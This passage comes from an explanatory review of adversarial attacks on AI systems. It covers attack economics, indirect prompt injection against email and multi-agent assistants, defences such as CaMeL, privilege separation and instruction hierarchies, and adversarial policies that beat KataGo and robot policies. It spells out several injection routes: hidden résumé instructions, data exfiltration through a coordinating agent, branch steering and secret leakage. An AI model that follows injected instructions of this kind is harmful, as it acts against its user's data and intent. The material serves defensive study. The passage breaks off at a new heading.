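Raff and colleagues took most of their case studies from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation. They added some well-known papers that claimed practical attacks. They left out cases with no other detailed account and cases that needed only human effort, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. For each attack, they asked whether the attacker had an easier route, whether it would achieve a realistic goal, whether ordinary security could have stopped it, and whether anyone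 had carried it out maliciously outside research.

| Case | Main limit on the case as evidence of real danger | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an approved list hid malware from the antivirus program Cylance | Outside researchers reported it to the company | A robust model |
| Researchers copied a translation service by querying it | They copied one language pair out of thousands | None needed |
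| A face recognition company left its data and code exposed online | Outsiders reported the leak | Keep the original data offline and return only "match" or "no match" |
| A patch on a hat blocked face recognition | The patch draws attention to the wearer | Crop out the patch, or have a person check |
| Researchers copied Proofpoint's spam filter to find ways past it | Other parts of the system still worked | None needed |
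| Fraudsters used fake faces to invoice a Chinese tax office | Ordinary identity checks could have stopped it | Register people in person and issue cryptographic keys |
| Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results | None, but the effect on Google was slight | None needed |
| A played sound fooled a voice login | It needed a known room and a set distance | Accept only registered devices |

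Of the eight cases, only the tax-office fraud was a criminal attack with a known large loss, $77 million. Better identity checks might have prevented it, which is consistent with the engineering argument, but the office did not have them. The Cylance and Proofpoint cases are also stronger evidence of danger than the label "reported by researchers" suggests. Both attacks worked on products in use, and researchers reporting them first does not show that criminals would have failed. Because the eight cases were selected, they cannot show how common such attacks are.

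Most of the controls that Raff and colleagues recommend involve no change to the model. A company can require a payment card or security key before accepting queries, add hand-written rules, and retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate an upper limit on r. If they check 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that r is below 0.1%, as long as the checkers would recognise an attack.

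Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, and recommend work on robust models for them. They also see a need for this work when customers can take a product apart, as with Cylance, or when hackers have already stolen a company's data.

### How much access outsiders have

These cost estimates depend on what an attacker can see and change. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6% reported the conditions for a black-box attack.

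Among the participants, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit. Grosse and colleagues compared 11 black-box attacks, 8 of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, which would be enough for those 8 attacks.

This supports the complaint that researchers assume too much access, but a third of systems is still a large share. The survey also relied on what participants knew and chose to report, and 19.1% did not answer the question about the number of queries. Participants' knowledge of AI security did not correlate with how much access outsiders had. Grosse and colleagues suggest that business models or industry may explain the differences in access. If so, companies may be limiting attackers by accident, and could open up their systems without considering the risk.

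Network intrusion detectors, which watch a company's traffic for signs of an attack, give outsiders especially little access. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that most published attacks directly alter the numbers a detector computes from traffic, such as how long a connection lasts. A real attacker can only alter the packets, the small blocks of data sent over the network, and the altered packets must still reach their target and do their damage. Some numbers depend on the target's replies, which the attacker does not control. Others are linked, so an attacker cannot, for example, make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets.

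Outsiders do not see the detector's alarms, so they cannot test one version of an attack after another. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attacker who had broken in far enough to see the alarms could use trial and error and would not need gradients. They do not rule out that an outsider could change packets blindly, infer the detector's verdict from side effects, or train a substitute detector on similar data. Their experiments suggest that regular retraining can weaken gradient attacks even when the new data contains no examples of them.

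However, calling evasion as a whole impractical goes too far. elShehaby and Matrawy accept one published attack as practical. It alters raw packets without knowledge of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues also praise a study in which the attacker alters live traffic without knowing which packets will follow.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested about 2,200 configurations of the detector against a white-box attacker who directly controlled its input numbers. The attack success rate, measured on the detector alone, rose as they added layers to the network. It also rose as they increased the number of features from 30 to 123, as one would expect if many tiny changes add up. A small network with few features resisted the attacks better than deeper networks that had been trained on attacks to resist them (adversarial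 training).

Removing too many features weakened detection. The smallest network caught 94.7% of malicious traffic with 12 features and 99.9% with 30, and some of the 12-feature detectors were also easier to attack than those with 30. The study used one traffic dataset and three gradient attacks, a kind that elShehaby and Matrawy consider unrealistic. A detector that resists these attacks might still miss an attacker who changes packets blindly.

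### Why a short list of incidents is weak evidence

In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. Attackers may seldom try such methods, or their attacks may go unrecognized. A fraudulent payment that gets past a detector looks like an honest one in the bank's records, at least until a customer complains. Even when a company finds the fraud, it may not be able to tell how the attacker found the weakness. Earlier surveys that Apruzzese and colleagues cite found that many developers had never thought about securing their models, so they were unlikely to be looking for attacks.

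The stakes may also have been too low so far to attract attackers. A wrong label on a photograph is worth little to an attacker, but control of a system that can send money or run code is worth much more, which raises V in the formula p × V − C.

Language models can lower C, the cost per attempt. A person can attack one by writing ordinary sentences, with no gradients and little technical skill. Attackers can also use language models to reword the same attack in many ways, which is close to what Berlin called the expensive part. If an attempt works 1% of the time and success is worth $500, an attacker who spends $100 per attempt loses $95 each time on average. At $1 per attempt, the attacker gains $4 on average and has a reason to make thousands of attempts, so a low success rate gives much less protection.

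Supporters of the engineering argument can answer that defenders should plan for some attacks to succeed. *AI Cyber League*, by the security research community AI Village, argues that even a language model that is right 99.999% of the time needs a system designed for the other 0.001%. It quotes Pedram Keyani, an early member of Facebook's site integrity team, recalling that the team judged itself by how fast it detected and responded to new attacks. Speed matters because an attacker who finds one input that works can keep sending it until someone blocks it.

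Raff and colleagues do not expect the economic protection to last either. They write that if companies improve only their ordinary security, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore advise companies to include robust models in at least their long-term plans.

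## The view that the fault lies in trusting untrusted input

People who hold the third view start from a system's design. They expect attackers to fool models from time to time, and ask what a fooled model can make the system do. The model's weakness matters much less if it can make the system do very little.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues argued for this approach in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), after examining machine learning systems with millions of users at Microsoft, with full access to the code and models. Researchers usually judged a model by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after an attacker changes each one by no more than a small distance ε. Evtimov and colleagues think this is the wrong guarantee for a deployed system, because most attackers cannot edit the pixels that reach a model, and those who can have no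 reason to keep their changes small. A guarantee about small pixel changes does not cover, for example, an attack they cite in which other researchers projected images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around a road, and made a car stop or leave its lane.

Many of the flaws they found at Microsoft lay in ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to reject an invalid input, the models after it processed data they could not handle, and an attacker could compromise the whole system. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the software, so a system could limit attacks by no longer responding after several suspicious inputs. They do not name the products or count the flaws, so it is hard to judge how common such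 problems are elsewhere.

Rejecting invalid inputs is also difficult in practice. Evtimov and colleagues point out that many applications have no clear definition of a valid input, and that the models that screen inputs are themselves brittle. Language models make the problem worse, because the same sentence can be harmless in one part of the input and an attack in another.

### How text becomes an instruction

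In the earlier example of prompt injection, an email contained instructions for an assistant to forward its user's inbox to a stranger. The attack works in four steps.

1. The assistant's software builds a prompt by joining the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails.
2. It converts the prompt into a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as numbers.
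3. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Nothing in this calculation prevents a sentence in an email from steering the output as an instruction would.
4. The model outputs a request to forward the inbox, and the software carries it out with the user's permissions.

The stranger never had access to the inbox. The assistant did, and the stranger only had to influence the assistant.

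The software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in September 2022, after Riley Goodside showed that text submitted to GPT-3 for translation could replace the instruction to translate it. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) compared it to SQL injection, an attack on databases. A poorly written website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor can type an extra command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but one OpenAI model already accepted instructions and input separately, and the attack still worked on it. By April 2023 Willison thought the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the models then available.

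In these early examples the attacker typed directly into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in a web page or an email and wait for somebody else's assistant to retrieve them. Greshake and colleagues called this indirect prompt injection. Text invisible to a person reading a web page still influenced Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared reading untrusted text to running a stranger's program, and noted that the attacker needs almost no knowledge of the model.

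In December 2025, David C warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the comparison with databases can mislead. A database processes commands and data differently, which lets programmers enforce the boundary between them, but a language model only predicts the next token. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Six months later, the security researcher Ariel Fogel still described it as an unsolved architectural problem, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

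### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics about its use. Users could name a file to receive debugging information, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

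The user had no right to touch that file. The compiler was a deputy acting with two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and it had no way to specify which set to use. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Users pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name, so a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

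An email assistant is in a similar position, since it acts with its user's permissions while reading text from people who have none. David C argues that programmers can fix a compiler so that it no longer confuses its two sources of authority, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they have to limit the damage that confusion can do. David C cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, a model reading a stranger's email could not send email from the user's account, because the stranger has no permission to do so.

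### Restricting what a fooled model can do

The principle of least privilege is to give each part of a system only the permissions it needs. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a version in which one agent reads untrusted content and passes a summary to a second agent, which holds the dangerous tools. This separation alone improved resistance to attack 323-fold, and no attacks succeeded when the summary was also restricted to a fixed data format. Injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries, but the second agent did not act on it. An attacker who learned to fit instructions into the permitted fields might succeed more often.

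Willison's rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta", is that an agent is in serious danger if it can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta's "Rule of Two" lets an agent have at most two of these properties unless a person approves its actions. In Poireault's report, Fogel calls both rules helpful but incomplete, because attacks have worked with only two of the properties present. An agent that cannot send anything out might still delete files. Fogel also described attacks that lists of approved commands made easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list. For agents that write code unattended, Willison recommended in August 2026 running them in a sandbox (an isolated environment), restricting their network access and keeping passwords and cloud credentials out of their reach.

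Another remedy is to have a person confirm each risky action. This works well if there are few requests and the person can understand them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive person could miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters. Confirmation also takes the user's time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should judge defences of this kind by how much autonomy they leave the agent.

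Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want software to make the worst outcomes impossible, whatever the model outputs. They write that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that come closer to this goal.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get a different action from the list, if the attacker writes the request |
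| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted data | Change the contents of an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and the planning model handles the result without seeing it | Falsify the result |
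| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives | Falsify the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion, such as a database search |

Each design makes the agent less flexible. An agent that answers questions from a database, for example, can no longer choose a different search after seeing the first results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They work through ten applications, from booking assistants to medical chatbots, but do not measure how many attacks the designs stop or how many tasks they prevent the agent from doing.

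### CaMeL and one email

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind. CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model that has no tools.

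Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder there. The interpreter, a separate piece of ordinary software, then runs the program line by line.

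If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the instruction may well fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for forwarding mail. The privileged model never receives the instruction, and the program has no forwarding step. A cleverer attacker could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter tracks where each value came from, so it treats the address as untrusted because it came from an email. A policy allows the program to send mail only to trusted recipients, so if the address is not on the user's trusted list, the interpreter can stop and prompt the user.

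The same rule will stop the assistant when Bob has simply changed his address. Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and users who see too many requests for approval may start agreeing to everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through.

### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where a coordinating agent assigns work to several others. On 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in every agent lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On a different set of tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of attacks in which the agents carried out the attacker's goal from 12.9% to 0.2%.

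One reason for the lost tasks is that the privileged model has to write its program without seeing the tools' results, so it can't adapt to them. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of every tool's output format. They also left CaMeL's policies switched off, which makes the loss look smaller. When Garby, Gordon and Sands switched the policies on for a set of banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed half as many.

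CaMeL did worse in other tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of it on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced more open-ended tasks, in which the agent sometimes has to follow helpful instructions found along the way. CaMeL completed none of them, according to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026). That paper presents a newer system that also tracks where private data goes but lets the agent adjust its plan as it works. On AgentDojo it completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent, although the test assumed that the user approved every disclosure. CaMeL may therefore fail tasks more because it fixes the plan in advance than because it tracks the data.

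### What still gets through

CaMeL fixes which steps the agent can take, but untrusted text can still affect the data those steps use and which of them run. If a user asks for today's schedule to go to a manager, a malicious calendar entry can change the schedule that the manager receives. If the program contains a choice, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay it", a false date can determine which branch it takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It cannot add a step to the program, but an attacker may only want a false invoice paid.

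The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each with its own CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages and treats any request from the coordinator as trusted. The third agent's privileged model therefore read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address. When the researchers made the agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, none of the attacks succeeded.

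Garby and colleagues found subtler gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. When a program changes a value because of something secret, such as a bank balance, CaMeL marks the new value as secret. But a program can leave a value unchanged exactly when the balance is high. CaMeL then leaves the value unmarked, although anyone who sees it learns something about the balance. An attacker can also learn one bit of a secret from whether CaMeL blocks an attempt. Because CaMeL's software retries automatically, repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

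They built an alternative with a mathematical guarantee called noninterference. In simplified form, if *a* is a protected action and *u* and *u′* are any two versions of the untrusted text, then

P(*a* | *u*) = P(*a* | *u′*).

The attacker's choice of words does not affect the probability of the action. A computer-checked proof shows that this guarantee holds for every program in the language, though the proof does not cover what an attacker can learn from whether a program finishes. Because real tasks sometimes require accepting untrusted data, the language also lets a program explicitly declare such data acceptable, which weakens the guarantee. In 1,296 attacked runs on banking tasks, two attacks succeeded, both because the agent's plan had declared untrusted data acceptable.

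Even a perfectly secure agent reveals some information as it works, for example when it replies to an email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore counts a leak against an agent only if a reference version of the same agent would not have leaked the same information.

### Teaching models whom to obey

Other researchers think developers can train models to draw the boundary themselves. Their main idea is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as giving each instruction a level of authority that depends on how much the designer trusts its source. When two instructions conflict, the one with the higher level takes precedence. The developer's instructions usually outrank the user's, which outrank anything in a retrieved document. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce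 Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three such levels.

A model that has learned this well would not need a fixed plan. It could read an email, revise its next step and still ignore the stranger's instruction. Some evidence suggests that training helps. Without CaMeL, the older GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 36.1% of the multi-agent attacks run by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 did so in 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of 949 attempts. CaMeL could therefore prevent few attacks on the two newer models, and it still made them fail at more of their ordinary tasks. However, these attacks came from a fixed collection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which attackers who adapted to their targets had some success against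 every leading model.

Models also break the hierarchy in simpler tests. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting instructions from different sources. Some models followed the higher-ranking instruction less than 18% of the time. Adjusting values inside the models as they ran raised this to as much as 92%. But an attacker can keep trying, and Willison argues that even 99% is a failing grade in security. If a model resists 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

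Training does not remove the need for careful design either, because the model still needs information about where each piece of text came from. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to ignore instructions in a channel marked as untrusted, leaves out cases where nobody has labelled the source, as well as cases, common in ordinary work, where the agent should follow instructions in the data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that training makes labelling errors more dangerous, because a model gives more weight to any text that carries a privileged label. Some attackers already forge these labels.

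The two approaches are compatible, since training a model makes each attack less likely to succeed and a restrictive design limits the damage when one does. Their supporters disagree mainly about flexible agents. Supporters of training hope to make such agents safe enough to use, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would rather build narrower ones until someone can guarantee that flexible ones are safe.

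### When the untrusted text is what the system must judge

A system that screens job applications has to assess the applicant's text, so it can't ignore that text the way an email assistant can ignore a stranger's instructions and still do its job. If the protected action *a* is an invitation to interview and the untrusted input *u* is the résumé, P(*a* | *u*) has to change with *u* for the system to be useful, which violates noninterference.

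Design still helps protect the other applicants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a program that puts all the résumés into one prompt and asks for a ranking. An applicant could hide a sentence in white text that tells the model to reject everyone who worked for a certain company. If a separate model scores each résumé and ordinary software sorts the scores, that sentence cannot affect anyone else's score. The applicant can still raise their own score, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that a particularly good-looking résumé would do the same.

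That comparison makes the design look safer than it is. An employer can check an applicant's invented ten years of experience, but an applicant who uses hidden text to get a higher score may have claimed nothing false. A stricter version of the design reduces this problem. The model extracts only specific facts, such as years of experience and degrees, and ordinary software calculates the score from them. An injected instruction then has to produce a false fact, and a recruiter can compare "15 years" with the three years on the page. However, the score leaves out anything that can't be extracted this way, such as the quality of a cover letter.

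Recommendations raise the same problem. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to book one hotel and an attacker had planted praise for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the planted praise when it quoted the reviews. The test counted this as a successful attack, even though the policy allowed the agent to show reviews to the user. Rules about where text may go can't be used to tell whether a review is honest.

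Designers can still limit the consequences of a bad verdict, for example by letting the system suggest candidates but not reject them. The verdict itself depends on how well the model resists manipulation. Even fewer such limits are possible for a Go program, because its opponent's moves are untrusted input and it has to respond to every move.

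## Whether a policy can fail when it perceives everything correctly

A Go program receives the exact position of every stone. If an opponent can still reliably make it lose, the weakness found in image classifiers extends beyond perception as engineers usually define it. The first evidence came from simulated robots, and the Go result followed about three years later. Researchers have found more cases in driving software, some less clear-cut.

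### A blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked policies that control simulated robots in two-player games. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Each policy gets the exact positions of both robots' joints from the simulator, not from cameras, along with the speeds of its own joints and the forces on them. Other researchers had trained these policies by self-play against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps.

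Gleave and colleagues froze one policy, the victim, so that it stopped learning, and trained a new opponent to beat it. Such an opponent is called an adversarial policy. It can make only moves that the game allows, so it cannot alter the victim's inputs directly. Freezing the victim makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Let T(s′ | s, a, v) be the probability that the game goes from state s to state s′ when the attacker does a and the victim does v. The victim picks v with a fixed probability π(v | s), so the attacker faces

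P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(v | s) T(s′ | s, a, v),

where the sum runs over the victim's possible actions. The victim has become part of the environment, like gravity or the floor, and the attacker can use any standard method of learning by trial and error. Gleave and colleagues rewarded the attacker for winning and penalised it for losing or drawing. They let it observe the victim's actions but not its parameters. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victim had received.

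The resulting blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner toppled over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its games, while a normal one won 47%.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the result. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, although random movement produced activity inside the victim's network almost as unusual as the attack did. The attack was less impressive in other games. In a penalty shoot-out, even the random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of games against some victims. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the game, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but two others lost only 62% and 45% of games, and normal opponents did better against those two.

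Gleave and colleagues then repeated the running game with a runner that could not see its opponent. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position.

| | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

Being unable to see the blocker hurt the runner against a normal opponent but almost completely protected it against the adversarial one. The attack therefore worked through the runner's observations, as an altered photograph does, except that the blocker really was lying in that position and the runner received its coordinates without error. The runner used this correct information badly. Gleave and colleagues point out that more information never makes an ideal reasoner worse off on average.

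The number of coordinates the attacker controls may matter, as the number of features does with a fraud detector. In sumo, the attacker did much worse with four-legged robots, whose positions take 15 numbers to describe, than with humanoids, whose positions take 24. This comparison is only suggestive, because four-legged robots are presumably also harder to topple.

Training the runner against the blocker reduced the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new blocker trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first had. Unlike the first, it won by tripping the runner, lying in its path. Tripping is closer to ordinary blocking, so this is weaker evidence that the blocker made the runner's policy malfunction.

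*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) trained attackers against a policy in simulated football, where policies receive a map of the players' and ball's positions. Attackers that could also read the victim policy's internal activity did as well after 5 million training steps as the others did after 50 million. Developers have this access to their own models and outsiders usually don't, so developers should be able to find such flaws first. Other testers search for situations, rather than opponents, that make a policy fail. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) divided a simulated football pitch into 160 cells and searched each for positions where a trained policy did much worse than a reference policy.

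### How KataGo chooses a move

The robot policies were not especially good at their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, to test whether stronger players have such weaknesses too.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

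KataGo's neural network takes the board as input and has two main outputs. One gives a probability for each possible next move, and the other estimates the chance of winning. The program then checks these outputs by searching ahead. It follows a promising move, a promising reply and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass is called a visit. During training, the network learns to predict both the moves the search selects and the winner of each self-play game.

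Without any search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human.

### Training an opponent to beat it

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. They trained a randomly initialised network on games against a frozen KataGo. A program in ordinary self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the adversary used KataGo's network, so it could plan around KataGo's particular mistakes. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so the researchers started it against an early version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they switched to later versions and then let KataGo search more.

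The first adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass too early. Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the computer scoring rules in use. After training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After its final move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. But the attack rarely worked once KataGo searched even a little, and a hand-written rule against early passing defeated it completely.

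The researchers then trained a second adversary against a version of KataGo with that rule. This adversary was trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo and found a much more serious flaw.

In a typical game, the adversary plays weak moves from the beginning, and KataGo soon estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. The adversary sets up a small group that appears to be lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually join up in a loop. Over more than a hundred moves, the adversary encircles the loop from outside. KataGo could save its stones with a straightforward move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere. The adversary captures the whole loop, and KataGo loses a game it had been winning easily. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until one move before the capture.

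The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it earned a beginner's rank in more than 2,300 games on a public server. These results make it hard to argue that Wang and colleagues had simply trained a better Go player.

### More search helps, but not enough

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these tests.

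| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The last win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Even 58% would be remarkable for an opponent that plays like a beginner.

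KataGo's search can miss a simple danger despite so much calculation because it relies on the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates the loop as safe in every position the search reaches, more visits won't correct the mistake until some line of play reaches the capture. If the program considered ten moves at every turn, looking six moves ahead would take up to 10⁶ positions, and looking eight ahead would take up to 10⁸. KataGo's search is more selective than that, but the number of positions still rises steeply with depth.

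The adversary seems to have learned to exploit this. Wang and colleagues examined 25 games that an earlier version of the adversary had won against KataGo when KataGo used little search. On average, the capture could come 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid defeat. The average was 8.4 moves in 25 games that the final version won against KataGo when KataGo used 10 million visits.

More search corrected many errors. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the decisive mistake with 1,600. But in all five positions tested from games it had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

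### The same trick against other programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both playing at settings the researchers expected to be superhuman. Those rates are low, but a beginner would normally win none. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it still predicted its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo.

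A person could adapt the adversary's method better than the adversary could. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the research team. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against several leading Go programs.

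The human results suggest that the programs share a general weakness, because an attack that depended on one exact sequence of moves would fail against another program or when a person played it from memory. But all these programs learned Go in broadly similar ways, so the results are weaker evidence about systems trained by other methods. KataGo's developers have since trained it on looped groups, which stopped the original adversary but not a retrained one.

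### Cars that stop for boxes beside the road

A self-driving car usually has a separate planner, software that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lane. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether harmless objects could make a planner stop or give up a manoeuvre unnecessarily. It examined three planners from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo (versions 3.0 and 5.0) and Autoware.

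PlanFuzz, a tool for testing the planning software in self-driving cars, was used on planners that had been given the true size and position of every object, so any error had to come from the planning. Its developers wrote rules for what a sensible planner should do, such as not stopping in an empty lane because of stationary objects wholly outside it. PlanFuzz then moved objects around within these rules, favouring positions that brought the planner closer to a decision to stop. It found nine flaws. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, in seven cases by stopping it permanently, and the other could cause an emergency stop. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the nine in 24 hours.

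One flaw in Apollo takes only subtraction to explain. The planner keeps 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object. If boxes stand just outside both edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the planner calculates the free width as

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

The car is 2.11 metres wide with its mirrors, so the planner concluded that the lane was blocked, though the lane was empty. In another case, Apollo waited at a stop sign for two parked bicycles, which it had listed as vehicles with the right of way. It also gave up changing lanes because it counted a car behind, still in its own lane, as occupying the next one.

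Wan and colleagues ran three of the attacks in a simulator with the complete driving software, including perception. Autoware, which keeps 1.2 metres clear, stopped about ten metres before two boxes beside the road and had not moved half an hour later. This was a system-level failure, at least in simulation. The researchers then drove a real car by hand past a box and a bin and ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data. In every frame, it located both objects correctly and decided to stop.

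One of the nine flaws was probably a coding mistake. The other eight came from deliberately cautious margins and rules, which a developer could not remove without risking collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink at low speed, but they did not test them.

These planners show that a car can have an accurate description of the road and still make a decision that an attacker wants. They consist of hand-written rules, so they are not evidence that *learned* decision-makers are especially weak.

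### Learned planners in traffic

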